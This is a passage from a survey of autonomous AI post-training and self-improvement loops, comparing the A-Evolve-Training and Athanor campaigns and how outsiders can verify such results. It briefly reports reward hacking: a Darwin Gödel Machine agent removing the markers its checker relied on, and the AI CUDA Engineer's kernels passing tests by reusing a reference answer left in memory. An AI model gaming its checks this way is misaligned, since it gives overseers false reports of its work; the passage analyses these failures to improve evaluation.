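Benchmarks also differ in whether the agent may use a teacher, a stronger model that writes or corrects training data. CoEvoBench allows one up to a price limit. PostTrainBench bans the use of its OpenAI key for this purpose, but Rank and colleagues regard distillation in general as a legitimate way to make progress. With a teacher, a high score partly reflects the teacher's quality, and the agent's contribution is choosing what to ask and what to keep.

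Athanor forbids teacher models, but its agents still learned from stronger models indirectly, because they trained on public datasets whose publishers had distilled much of the data from such models. The vendor's model benefits more directly, since the company says it distilled its small Qwen3 models from its own larger ones. Whether or not a benchmark allows teachers, success shows that agents can move existing abilities into a smaller model. None of these benchmarks tests the situation of a developer trying to improve the strongest model in the world, who has no better model to copy from.

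## Two autonomous post-training campaigns: A-Evolve-Training and Athanor

Two campaigns in 2026 gave researcher agents far more time and hardware than PostTrainBench does. Amazon's A-Evolve-Training, reported in June, spent several weeks training a model with 30 billion weights and entered it in a public competition. In Athanor, reported in October by ByteDance and three American universities, four agents spent 104 hours turning a base model with 4 billion weights into a general-purpose one. Both campaigns produced models that performed nearly as well as the human-made models they were compared with. A-Evolve-Training never lets a candidate start from an earlier winner, while Athanor's best model is built almost entirely from earlier ones.

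### A-Evolve-Training: one workspace, eight workers

The competition was the NVIDIA Nemotron Model Reasoning Challenge on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests. Every team started from the same model, Nemotron 3 Nano, and trained it to solve puzzles by inferring a hidden rule from a few examples. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) describes the contest from a competitor's perspective. The nine kinds of puzzle ranged from Roman numerals to cryptarithms (puzzles in which symbols stand for unknown digits). Teams had 9,500 solved puzzles to train on, and the hidden test had about 500.

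Teams could submit only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen model. Patel's adapter had about 880 million weights, or 2.7% of the model. The task was therefore much narrower than building a general assistant from a base model.

Shi and colleagues gave their system a starting workspace that a human had written and checked. It holds the starting model and working code for building data, training and evaluation. Each round then has four steps:

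1. **Copy the workspace.** Eight workers each get a fresh copy, so a recipe from round 4 has the same starting point as one from round 1.
2. **Run the experiments.** One worker repeats the baseline, and the other seven each explore a different kind of change, such as a new data mixture or a new training schedule. The workers are otherwise identical. Each one edits the code and data, launches GPU jobs, fixes failures, evaluates several checkpoints and writes up its results.
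3. **Collect the evidence.** Another agent reads all eight write-ups, looks up the public leaderboard and writes a report with five fixed sections. One section compares the development scores with the leaderboard scores.
4. **Rewrite the policy.** A "meta agent" uses the report to write the search policy for the next round. The policy contains the current best settings, the directions to explore, the size of gain that counts as real and a list of dead ends.

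The workers have no memory of earlier rounds, so the policy is their only link to past work. The meta agent also has permanent rules that it cannot edit. They require it to treat the leaderboard as the final authority, watch the gap between the two scores, and move to a new kind of experiment if the leaderboard score stalls for two rounds.

An earlier version of the system imitated a human research team, with separate agents for data, training and evaluation that passed unfinished work to one another. Shi and colleagues say it failed for two reasons. First, today's agents are most useful when they can reason about the whole problem, which narrow roles prevent. Second, building on half-finished work carried forward accidental differences along with the intended ones, so nobody could tell which change had produced a gain. They give no scores for that version, so it is hard to judge how badly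 it did or which problem mattered more.

### The round in which the development score misled the loop

| Round | Main changes | Development score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (the human-written workspace) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Training schedule, optimizer settings, adapter size | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combinations of earlier gains, more attention to noise | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Data aimed at the weakest puzzles | 0.93 | 0.85 |
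| 4 | Rebalanced data, new rule for choosing checkpoints | 0.89 | 0.86 |

For two rounds, the development and leaderboard scores rose together. In round 3, the workers focused on equation puzzles, where the model had long been stuck at about 65%. Some candidates reached 82% on these puzzles and 0.93–0.94 on the development questions overall, but their leaderboard scores stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. When another experiment gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the development score on equations fell but the leaderboard score did not.

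The meta agent then stopped requesting higher development scores and requested changes that might lower them while raising the leaderboard score. Workers rebalanced the puzzle types in the training data and chose checkpoints by a reweighted average. In round 4, the development score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86.

Shi and colleagues regard this change of policy as a discovery because the system revised what it counted as evidence. But humans had anticipated this kind of failure, since the permanent rules already required the meta agent to trust the leaderboard and watch for a gap. The agent itself worked out which part of the development score was misleading and designed experiments around that, which is useful research but closer to following a good protocol than to inventing one.

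Patel's breakdown of the test suggests why the work on equations raised the test score so little. Numerical equations make up 7.7% of the test, so a gain of 17 points on them adds at most 1.3 points to the total. The development score rose by 9 points, which the equations could explain only if they made up over half of the development set.

A score of 0.93 is also suspiciously high. Cryptarithms make up 8.6% of the test, so a model that solved everything except the cryptarithms would score only 0.914. Patel tried eleven ways of teaching the model to solve the main kind of cryptarithm and never got above 7%. Amazon's system scored 0.85 on the leaderboard, so it probably hadn't solved many of them. The high score more likely arose because its development set had too few cryptarithms or because its training data had come to resemble the development questions. Patel held back a representative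 sample of the official puzzles, and accuracy on it predicted test accuracy well, so the false lead in round 3 was probably avoidable.

The evidence that the new policy helped is also weak. On 500 questions, a score of 0.86 has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the gain from 0.85 to 0.86 is about five questions. According to NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard*, a July 2026 review of the competition, repeated submissions could differ by a few points. The rise from 0.80 to 0.86 over the whole campaign is much more likely to be real.

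*An AI ran the post-training loop for a 30B model*, A-EVO Lab's web page for the project, also reports that the system doubled the amount of data from one kind of puzzle, raising that data's share of the training mixture from 5.9% to 11.1%. The operators expected this to hurt the model on other puzzles, but its scores on them improved. According to the page, nobody has repeated the result.

### What eighth place was worth

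On 1 June 2026, the system's score of 0.86 ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries on the public leaderboard, where the top score was 0.87. The workers never saw the test questions, but the system checked the leaderboard in every round to decide what to try next. The score was therefore a development score for the loop as a whole, although Shi and colleagues call it held-out.

The competition continued after that date, and the best score rose to 0.92. By Patel's count, the final leaderboard had 4,355 teams, of which 2,236 scored at least 0.85 and 66 cleared 0.87. An unchanged score of 0.86 would have finished about 0.01 above the median and behind at least 66 teams. Scores were so close together that a difference of 0.01 could move an entry by many places.

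Kaggle decides the final places by a private ranking, which uses questions that do not count towards the public one. NVIDIA names re, vli and YS-L as the top three teams. Its review does not mention A-Evolve-Training, and A-EVO Lab reports only the public rank from 1 June. Places can change between the two rankings, as they did for one team that was second in the public ranking and finished sixth in the private one.

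Much of the system's score also came from its human-written starting point. Patel submitted an adapter that did nothing, and it scored 0.50. The starting workspace scored 0.80, so it supplied 30 of the 36 points between an untrained model and the final result. The four autonomous rounds supplied the other six, which were probably harder to get because four of the nine kinds of puzzle are easy to teach.

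The strongest human teams went further by changing how the model solves a puzzle. For cryptarithms, the winning team had the model memorise a catalogue of 4,205 patterns, so it only had to recall likely solutions and check them. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery*, did something similar for puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one eight-bit string into another. Their model learned to find which input bits affect the output and then read the rule off a table of examples, whereas other teams had the model guess the logical formula.

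Their model solved 96% of these bit puzzles, compared with 68% for Patel's. Bit puzzles make up about 17% of the test, so that gain adds almost five points to the score, nearly as much as A-Evolve-Training gained in all four rounds. Agnihotri and colleagues entered in the last two weeks, had 30 hours of GPU time per participant and finished seventh. The autonomous system ran for several weeks on clusters of H200 GPUs. Its reported gains came mostly from training settings, data mixtures and checkpoint selection rather than from a new way to solve a puzzle.

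Shi and colleagues have since run the same system on Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. They claim only that the loop ran to completion, because there are no human results to compare with at those sizes.

### Athanor: a sealed test and a shared record

Zhou and colleagues gave their four agents a harder task than a puzzle competition. The agents had to train Qwen3-4B-Base into a single model that was good at mathematics, logic, coding, general knowledge, following instructions and acting over many steps. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and had its own machine with eight GPUs. Their one-sentence goal was to raise the development score as high as possible. They could use public datasets and samples from models they had trained, but no teacher models.

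Each agent works in a sandbox and uses a single command, `athanor`, to start training jobs, request evaluations, import datasets and save checkpoints. Jobs run in the background, and the environment sends each result to the agent as soon as it arrives. Agents therefore spent 87% of their time waiting and 3.6% reasoning, while jobs occupied the GPUs for 93% of the available hours.

The evaluator is frozen and runs outside the sandbox, so an agent cannot change how the system grades its models. It returns every score and every graded answer, and it grades by fixed rules rather than with a language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine lacked this separation, which allowed one agent to remove the markers that its checker relied on.

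A shared record stores the agents' requests, results, notes and session logs, and the ancestry of every checkpoint. Agents can read each other's files and continue training each other's models. The record also let agents resume their work after the computing platform took back three of the four machines during the campaign.

The final test is a second set of six tasks that the agents did not know existed. Each matches a development task but uses different material. For example, the coding problems are from 2024 in the development suite and 2025 in the hidden suite, and the mathematics contests are from early 2025 in the development suite and November 2025 onwards in the hidden suite. The two logic tests are halves of the same puzzle collection, so that pair is a weaker test of whether the skill carries over to new material.

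To keep test questions out of the training data, the system removes any row that contains at least half of the 13-word sequences in a test question. This filter deleted 40,113 of about 384 million rows. It would miss a reworded question or one shorter than 13 words. After the campaign, the researchers scanned 61 of the datasets behind the final model in full and found no hidden test questions. Another 47 were lost or too large to scan in full.

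The environment took a lot of human work. Earlier versions prescribed a form for each recipe, an approval for each experiment and a central scheduler, all of which held back stronger agents. After each earlier campaign, the researchers read the logs and fixed whatever had slowed the agents down. They also supplied starter code for the main training methods. Run unchanged, that code raised the base model's score from 16.1 to 36.4 on the development suite and from 8.7 to 20.4 on the hidden suite. The gain on the hidden suite closed 30% of the gap between the base model and the vendor's model.

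### How the winning model came about

The final model has ancestors from all four agents. The table shows the best development score among those ancestors at each stage and the GPU time the listed training steps took.

| Stage | Best score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.7 | 185 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.7 | 306 |
| Merging and extrapolation | 65.5 | 0 |
| Self-distillation and more merging | 66.1 | 149 |

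**Fine-tuning.** Within the first hour, each agent assembled 300,000 to 600,000 training examples covering all six skills, then trained the base model on them once. The models of Agents 1, 3 and 4, which contributed to the final model, scored between 46.8 and 49.7.

Agent 3 read its model's failed answers and found that many repeated endlessly. Of 292 logic answers that hit the output limit, 238 were such loops. They appeared when the evaluator used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't fix the loops because it trains on randomly sampled answers, which rarely loop.

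Agent 3 therefore changed the training program so that each practice answer had a one-in-four chance of being decoded greedily. A greedy answer that looped scored zero. If a sampled answer to the same question did better, GRPO gave the loop a negative weight, which made loops less likely. After 20 steps, the number of loops on a small validation set had fallen from 86 to 18. The score on the next full evaluation rose from 49.7 to 57.3, but Agent 3 had also rebuilt its training problems, so the new decoding rule may not account for the whole gain. The other three agents adopted the rule within six hours, and Agent 4's model reached 61.7.

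**Merging and extrapolation.** Agent 4 then took a weighted average of three agents' models, which scored 63.3. Agent 3 tried moving further in the same direction. If θ₀ holds the weights of the base model and θₘ those of the merged model, the new weights are

$$\theta = \theta_0 + f\,(\theta_m - \theta_0)$$

With *f* = 1 this gives the merged model, and a larger *f* exaggerates everything that training changed. The logic score rose from 56.4 to 63.0 as *f* increased from 1.0 to 1.2, but the knowledge score fell from 66.8 to 63.8 between 1.1 and 1.3. Agent 4 used the same method on later models with *f* = 1.3 and reached 65.5.

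This stage added almost four points without any training. But it depended on three good models with different histories, and producing them had taken most of the GPU time.

**Self-distillation.** The agents had a merged model answer each training problem four times, kept the shortest correct answer, and trained the model on those answers. Agent 3's first round raised the score from 64.0 to 65.0, and its second added nothing. Averaging models from Agents 2 and 3 produced the final model, which scored 66.1.

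The agents trained the model on short answers to keep it from running out of space on hard logic puzzles, but the share of unfinished logic answers stayed at about 18%. The method can teach only what the model sometimes gets right. Agent 1 later looked for short solutions to puzzles with five houses and five attributes. The models had solved 157 of these puzzles, but only three had a correct answer under 8,000 tokens, so Agent 1 dropped the idea without using any GPU time on it.

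The final model's development score is an average of several runs, but some of its ancestors' scores come from a single run. From the second day, the agents re-evaluated 23 of their best checkpoints because they had noticed that record scores tended not to replicate. The first score was higher than the later average for 19 of the 23. Across all 23, it was higher by 0.4 points on average, and the largest gap was 1.1 points. The highest single score of the campaign was 66.9. Under a rule fixed in advance, the submission was the agents' checkpoint with the best development score, and the hidden suite was not used to choose it.

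### Level with one vendor model, behind two others

Zhou and colleagues compared the result with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the vendor's post-trained version of the model. The agents' model averaged 67.3 on the development suite, compared with 66.5 for the vendor's, and 48.2 on the hidden suite, compared with 47.9. The 95% confidence intervals for the differences are −0.8 to +2.4 on the development suite and −2.0 to +2.6 on the hidden suite. Both include zero, so the two models appear about equally good on these tests.

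The small lead also depends on the settings, which the researchers chose after the campaign, partly because the original limits on answer length were unfair to models that reason at length. Under the original settings, the vendor's model was slightly ahead on both suites, at 66.4 against 66.1 and 48.0 against 46.7, though those gaps are also within the range of chance.

The averages mask large differences between skills. The table gives scores on the hidden suite with the later settings. It includes Thinking-2507, a version the vendor trained to reason at length before answering.

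| Hidden task | Base model | Agents' model | Instruct-2507 | Thinking-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.3 | 33.3 | 42.5 | 60.5 |
| Logic | 10.3 | 62.5 | 77.7 | 92.0 |
| Coding | 14.7 | 37.9 | 33.6 | 55.1 |
| Knowledge | 12.7 | 43.3 | 36.5 | 49.6 |
| Instruction following | 13.0 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 46.5 |
| Multi-step action | 0.0 | 74.7 | 66.8 | 74.1 |
| Average | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 | 63.0 |

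The agents' model is clearly worse than Instruct-2507 at mathematics and logic, but it makes up the difference on other tasks. Its advantage in multi-step action comes from ALFWorld, a text-based household game. The agents trained the model on expert play from four of the game's task types, and the hidden suite used the other two. Without ALFWorld, the model would trail Instruct-2507 by 1.2 points on the hidden suite and 1.8 on the development suite. A model from a vendor with no reason to prepare for this game would naturally do worse at it.

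Thinking-2507 may be the more appropriate comparison. Like the agents' model, which was trained on long reasoning examples, it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Instruct-2507 has no separate reasoning phase and gives shorter answers. On the hidden suite, the agents' model trails Thinking-2507 by almost 15 points and also trails the vendor's older hybrid model, which scored 50.6. So the agents matched only Instruct-2507, the weakest of the vendor's three post-trained versions, and their model uses more tokens per answer.

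The result is still impressive for the price. The GPUs would cost about $10,800 to rent and the agents' use of Claude cost $1,074, for a total of about $11,800. The development score reached 60 after about $2,400, and the last six points cost around $8,000 more. These figures exclude the earlier campaigns and the engineers' work on the environment.

The price also excludes the cost of making the agents' fine-tuning data, most of which came from one public collection distilled from a stronger model.

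### Four agents, one dataset

That collection, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, made up 76–87% of the public data in every agent's first mixture. All four agents chose it within the first hour, and none ran a controlled comparison with another source. The agents looked at 43 of the 447 datasets in the pool and used 27.

Agent 3 noticed the problem at hour 36 and trained a new lineage from the base model on different data. After ten hours it was stuck at about 55, while the team's best model was near 62. Merging the two lineages lowered the logic score, so Agent 3 abandoned the new one. That was reasonable with a deadline coming, but the result is weak evidence about which data was better, because the main lineage had a head start of a day and a half and several agents had worked on it.

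The agents were also better at checking the form of their data than its content. They removed examples with unreadable answers or too much text, but they rarely checked whether the answers were right. One agent noted that some of the supposedly correct answers looked "like noise" and planned a filter for them, but never ran it.

Progress slowed as the models became more alike. During the last two days, no step in the winning lineage added new training data. Instead, the agents merged related models and trained models on their own answers. Zhou and colleagues compare this to the "idea basins" that Cai and colleagues found in long runs of a single agent. Four copies of one model tend to work in the same ways, so adding agents increased the amount of work much more than the variety of ideas.

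For the first 15.8 hours, the agents read each other's files but never used each other's checkpoints. The human operator then told them that only the team's best model would count, a rule that their instructions had left out. One agent fetched a teammate's checkpoint 56 seconds later. From hour 21, every new record came from a model that combined several agents' training. The message changed how the team worked without giving any research advice, which suggests that even small details of an autonomous campaign's instructions can affect its outcome.

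### Whether to build on earlier winners

| | A-Evolve-Training | Athanor |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the search | 32 candidates over several weeks | 500 jobs and 255 full evaluations in 104 hours |
| Starting point of a candidate | The same workspace every time | Any checkpoint the team has made |
| What carries over | A written policy | Checkpoints, code, notes and results |
| Who chooses the direction | The policy assigns one to each worker | Each agent chooses its own |
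| Final test | A leaderboard that also guided the search | A hidden suite, scored afterwards |

Shi and colleagues argue that building on earlier winners makes results impossible to interpret. When every candidate starts from the same place, a better score must come from its recipe or from luck, but when a candidate starts from the last round's winner, its score also reflects everything that happened to that winner. Athanor's record shows this problem, since Agent 3 changed its decoding rule and its training problems together and no experiment separated their effects. The campaign produced a good model but few firm conclusions about which choices made it good.

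Restarting also makes it harder to use methods that need an earlier model, such as merging and self-distillation, which raised Athanor's best score from 61.7 to 66.1. A loop that always starts afresh could include them only by repeating all the earlier training within one candidate. The listed steps in the winning lineage took about 640 GPU-hours, and all of the campaign's jobs used 3,086. Under A-Evolve-Training's rule, the same budget would have covered fewer than five candidates like the final one.

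Differences in model size don't explain the disagreement very well. Nemotron 3 Nano has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3.5 billion of them for each token, so running it takes roughly as much computation as running Athanor's 4-billion-weight model, though it needs more memory. Trials on it don't have to take weeks. Patel tested ideas on the same model for about $3.50 a round and trained the final adapters on a single GPU. A-Evolve-Training's trials were expensive at least partly because of how its operators chose to train.

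Building on earlier checkpoints also worked with that model. Patel collected its correct solutions to bit puzzles, trained it on them and repeated the process, much as Athanor's agents did in self-distillation. Accuracy rose from 53% to 66% and then to 68%. Agnihotri and colleagues got their best overall result by continuing to train their bit-puzzle model on the competition's full range of puzzles, though its accuracy on bit puzzles fell from 96.1% to 94.6%. That drop is an example of the risk Shi and colleagues had in mind, but testing each kind of puzzle separately was enough to reveal it.

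Noise is a better explanation, because A-Evolve-Training gained one or two points per round on a leaderboard with a standard error of about 1.6. It could easily have promoted a lucky candidate and built on it for weeks. Athanor's early gains were far larger than the error on its development suite, which had over 3,800 questions and games. A model that improves by eight points is safe to build on. By the last two days, Athanor's gains were also smaller than its measurement error, and building on the latest winning model gained the team very little.

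The failure of A-Evolve-Training's earlier version is weak evidence against inheritance, because that version's agents also had specialised roles and passed on unfinished work. Athanor's agents each did the whole job and shared finished checkpoints with known scores. Both teams therefore reject specialised roles, but only A-Evolve-Training also rejects inheritance.

Each design could also address a weakness in the other. A-Evolve-Training assigns seven different directions in every round, which would have forced some of Athanor's agents to try other data. Athanor keeps good models, which would have let A-Evolve-Training combine its winners. A loop could do both by giving the best checkpoints to workers without memory and assigning each worker a different direction. Fork-and-flush, which keeps an agent's files and deletes its conversation, benefited from a similar combination on smaller problems.

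Each design was tested in only one campaign, and the two campaigns used different tasks, so nobody can say how much either rule contributed. Athanor's four final models are not four independent repeats because they share most of their ancestors. A direct test would run several campaigns in Athanor's environment with the same agents and budget. Half would be allowed to reuse checkpoints, and the other half would always start from the base model. Three campaigns of each kind would cost about $71,000 at Athanor's prices.

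## What released code, checkpoints and logs let outsiders check

A researcher would need Athanor itself to run that comparison, and so far only its developers seem to have it. Many results on self-improvement loops have the same problem. The people who built the system also ran it, chose the tests and wrote the paper, so what others can check depends on what they release.

### Five checks

Outsiders can check a loop's results in five ways, and each needs a different release.

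| Check | What developers must release | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a discovered program | The program and, ideally, the test code | That it is correct and as good as claimed | How the loop found it, and at what cost |
| Re-score a checkpoint | The weights and exact evaluation settings | That the model gets the reported score | Where its abilities came from |
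| Retrain from the recipe | Data, code, settings and order of stages | That the recipe is enough to produce such a model | Who designed the recipe |
| Audit the logs and lineage | Session logs, ancestry, failed candidates and human messages | Who made each decision, and how many candidates the loop tried | Whether the logs are complete |
| Rerun the whole loop | The full system and access to its models | That the method can produce similar gains again | Whether the original run went as described |

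Outsiders can use a released checkpoint to confirm a score, but they can't tell from it whether a human steered the search. Suppose the agents get stuck halfway through a campaign and an engineer quietly repairs their training data. The final checkpoint still gets the reported score, and anyone who retrains from the recipe gets a similar model. Only the logs could show that the engineer intervened.

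Even to re-score a model, outsiders need the evaluation settings as well as its weights. Zhou and colleagues scored the vendor's Thinking-2507 model twice on Athanor's development suite. It got 56.8 with the campaign's limits on answer length and 80.5 with longer limits and different sampling settings. Its score on the household game rose from 0 to 93.1 because the campaign's limits had cut off its answers before it chose a move. An outsider who had to guess the settings could miss a published score by more than 20 points.

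Retraining a model requires everything that went into it, and developers can lose some of that. Athanor's final model descends from 108 agent-built datasets, 30 of which were lost with the machines' local disks before the final contamination scan. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt two of the fine-tuning mixtures from the recipe, which repairs part of the loss, but even they may no longer be able to repeat the training exactly.

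Logs also help outsiders assess claims of autonomy, as Athanor's records show. Zhou and colleagues say that humans gave no research advice, and readers can judge this claim because the paper lists the operator's messages and their times. At hour 59 the operator told the agents that they would have 144 hours instead of 72. At hour 97 the operator sent each agent figures on how many of its answers had hit the length limit. The researchers count this as a statement of fact. A sceptic could call it advice, since it points to a specific weakness, but all four agents had already made their final submissions.

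An audit still relies on the developers to keep the log honestly. Athanor writes each request to its journal before starting the job, so even a failed experiment leaves an entry, but the developers control the storage. They could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the log at intervals, which would expose later edits but not entries that were already missing. The log of one campaign also leaves out what the humans learned from earlier campaigns and built into the tools.

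### The AI CUDA Engineer

In the best-known case of outsiders overturning a result, they used only the first check. On 20 February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system in which language models write and improve GPU kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. The company reported that the kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard machine learning library, and published more than 17,000 of the kernels.

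Users of the social network X started rerunning Sakana AI's kernels within a day. One kernel with a reported speed-up of about 150 times was about three times slower than PyTorch when it did the calculation correctly. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that Sakana AI's own timing runs had given wildly different results, which should have been a warning.

The fault was in the test code. It ran PyTorch's version first to get the right answer, then ran the new kernel and compared the two outputs. The new kernel did not do the whole calculation, but the GPU gave it a block of memory that still held PyTorch's answer, so the outputs matched.

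Sakana AI confirmed the problem within days, apologised, and said it had tightened the test code and would revise the paper. It also said the system had exploited other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. In September 2025 its researchers published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which introduced a benchmark designed to close such loopholes.

Outsiders could find this fault only because the company published the kernels rather than just a table of speed-ups. Users knew where to look because a 150-fold gain over well-optimized code was implausible. A false gain of 20% would have attracted much less attention, and nobody was going to inspect 17,000 kernels by hand. Outsiders can quickly find large errors in released programs, but smaller ones can survive unless someone reruns the whole collection with better tests.

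### AlphaEvolve and its open reimplementations

Google DeepMind published many of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results in a public notebook but kept the system itself private. For some of these results, the first check is as good as a proof. AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres around a central sphere in 11 dimensions comes from a list of 593 points. The arrangement is valid if no two points are closer together than the farthest point is from the origin:

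$$\min_{x \neq y}\|x-y\| \ \ge\ \max_{x}\|x\|$$

This condition guarantees that the directions to any two points differ by at least 60 degrees, so the spheres don't overlap. A computer can check all 175,528 pairs in seconds, so outsiders don't have to trust Google about the result. The 23% faster kernel for Gemini is harder to check, because a proper test would require Google's own training code and data on which matrix shapes the kernel's users need.

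A list of points also contains no information about the search that produced it, such as how many attempts failed or what hints the prompt contained. Researchers who wanted to study the method therefore built their own versions. Asankhya Sharma released OpenEvolve in May 2025, and Sakana AI followed with ShinkaEvolve in September.

OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both got nearly the same result as AlphaEvolve on one of its simpler problems, packing 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. OpenEvolve's documentation reports a total of 2.634, against about 2.635 for AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve slightly exceeded AlphaEvolve's total after trying only 150 candidate programs.

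Gideoni and colleagues' comparison on nine problems is a broader test. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's published result on the circle problem (2.63598 against 2.63586) and matched it on two others. It came within 5% on five more, though records on these problems are often broken by much smaller margins. It fell far short on the sphere problem.

The reimplementations show that the general approach works, but they don't reproduce all of AlphaEvolve's results. They also can't show that the original results were exaggerated, because nobody outside Google knows AlphaEvolve's budget for these problems. Gideoni and colleagues think it was much larger than theirs.

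The same paper's test of expert hints is also a rare rerun of a published ShinkaEvolve result. The system reliably found the published circle packing only with its original prompt, so the released code alone was not enough. The check was only partly independent, since Risi works at Sakana AI and Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there. But the paper argues that simpler methods do as well, so its authors had little reason to favor ShinkaEvolve.

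Google Cloud customers can now run AlphaEvolve itself on the old problems, but they can't read its code, and the models it uses have probably changed since 2025.

### What six systems have released

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| System | Code for the loop | Final product | Records of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Public | Code of the evolved agents | Logs of the models' outputs |
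| Hyperagents | Public | Code of the evolved agents | Experiment logs |
| ASI-Evolve | Public framework | Best designs, described in the paper | Summary statistics in the paper |
| AIDE² | No release announced | Main mechanisms, described in the paper | Accepted steps and some rejected rewrites, with grades |
| A-Evolve-Training | No release found | No release found | A short summary of each round |
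| Athanor | "Open" according to the paper, but no public repository found | No download found | Lineage, timeline and excerpts from the agents' notes |

The two oldest harness-evolving systems are the easiest to audit. Their language models never change, so there are no new weights to publish, and the whole product is code that anyone can read.

Shi and colleagues wrote in June that the release date for **A-Evolve-Training**'s code, starting workspace and checkpoints was still "to be confirmed", and none of these seems to have been released since. The A-EVO Lab project page has the report and a citation but no code or weights. A copy of the lab's GitHub page, with news up to 11 June, links to public code for two of the lab's other papers, but only to a report, a blog post and a paper for the training project.

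A-EVO Lab does have a public framework, *A-EVOLVE Monorepo*, which is easy to mistake for the training system because the names are almost the same. The framework improves an agent's tools, skills and prompts without changing the model. Shi and colleagues say they developed the training system with an internal version of it. The public version includes a sample session from February 2026, in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 practised using simulated apps. The session includes the agent's observations, the proposed changes, the result of each task and a full log. A similar package for the training campaign would let outsiders answer most of the questions about it.

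Every worker had to write up its recipe, scores and failures, so such records exist. Outsiders could use them to check how often the system submitted to the leaderboard, which the report leaves out, and so how much luck may have raised its best score. They could also check whether the workers read other competitors' advice. Participants wrote over 1,000 discussion posts, and according to NVIDIA, the top three teams all extended a method that another competitor, Tong Hui Kang, had shared openly. Zhou and colleagues note that the A-Evolve-Training report mentions fetching the leaderboard but does not specify any wider internet access. If the workers could read the forum, some of their six-point gain may have come from human ideas.

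At present, only Shi and colleagues can audit their result, although they repeatedly call it auditable. Outsiders can't easily confirm even the leaderboard score, because neither the report nor the project page gives the name of the Kaggle entry.

Outsiders lack the code of AIDE₈₅, the final agent from **AIDE²**. With it, they could check the main claim cheaply. Srikanth and colleagues limited each run to $5 on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench and $15 on the weather task, so testing one agent on all three, with the same numbers of tasks and repeats, would cost at most $875. Rerunning the loop would be harder because the agent that wrote the rewrites is Weco's own production system.

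The final **Athanor** model is a weighted average of three earlier checkpoints, with weights of one half, one quarter and one quarter. If the developers published all four models, anyone could recompute the average without any training and confirm the last step of the lineage almost exactly.

### Independent reruns

No outside group appears to have rerun Hyperagents, ASI-Evolve, AIDE², A-Evolve-Training or Athanor. AIDE² and Athanor appeared only in September and October 2026, so the lack of reruns isn't yet much evidence about those two. Most existing reruns come from researchers who needed an older system as a baseline for their own.

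| System | Rerun by | Original result | Result of the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| autoresearch | *Large Discovery Models* | val_bpb fell by 0.028 | fell by 0.030 |
| autoresearch | Ferreira and colleagues | val_bpb fell by 0.028 | fell by 0.014 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Wang and colleagues | SWE-bench +30.0 points, Polyglot +16.5 | +13.3 and +6.8 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Liu and colleagues | SWE-bench +16.7 points, Polyglot +10.2 | +5.0 and +27.1 |
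| AutoTrainess | Du and colleagues | 3.7 points above a plain agent | 12.9 points below a plain agent |

Autoresearch has the best record, probably because it is public, small and cheap to run, while AutoTrainess clearly failed. The direction of the result held up for both Gödel machines, but the sizes of the gains varied greatly.

The later groups used other models, hardware, starting agents or budgets, so none of these is an exact repeat, and different results don't show that any original figure was wrong. They are better evidence about whether a method works in new conditions, which is arguably more useful. They are also biased against the old system, since researchers presenting a new one benefit when the old one does badly and have less reason to tune it well.

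### Four obstacles to checking

Outsiders may be unable to verify a result even when everything is published, partly because companies withdraw the commercial models it depends on. In the SWE-bench experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic withdrew that model in October 2025, five months after the paper came out, so nobody can now repeat the experiment exactly.

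Open-weight models avoid the problem of retirement because anyone can keep a copy. Liu and colleagues evolved agents on such a model, and Lee and colleagues used one for every job in their loop. However, many of the strongest researcher agents run on commercial models, so allowing only open models would exclude some of the most important results. Retirement also matters less for post-training, where it prevents only the fifth check. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 ran Athanor's experiments, but the final model is a modified version of Qwen3-4B-Base, which anyone can download.

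Cost is also mainly a problem for the fifth check. At Athanor's prices, these are the approximate costs of each kind of repeat:

| Repeat | Cost |
|---|---|
| One full evaluation of a checkpoint | up to $12 |
| Retraining the winning lineage | $2,200 |
| Rerunning the whole campaign | $11,800 |

A university group could afford to run any of these once, but not the several campaigns needed to measure how much the results vary. A Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench cost almost twice as much as the whole campaign. Shared records can reduce the expense. Srikanth and colleagues compared Weco's human-built agent with six others on FML-Bench without rerunning those six, because the benchmark's developers gave them the results.

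Partial reruns can also answer some questions cheaply. For example, an outsider could separate the effects of the two changes that Athanor's Agent 3 made together by training its fine-tuned checkpoint on the new problems, with and without the new decoding rule. A typical reinforcement learning job took 1.6 hours, or about $45 if it used all eight GPUs, so eight runs of each version would cost around $700. But this would require an intermediate checkpoint, and developers who release weights usually publish only the final ones.

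Chance variation makes a full rerun hard to interpret. By the earlier formula for comparing recipes, two single runs of the same loop can easily differ by 2.8 times the standard deviation between runs. For the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, that is about 6.5 points, so a rerun that reached 33% would not contradict a reported 38%. If developers published their best run, reruns should also score slightly lower on average.

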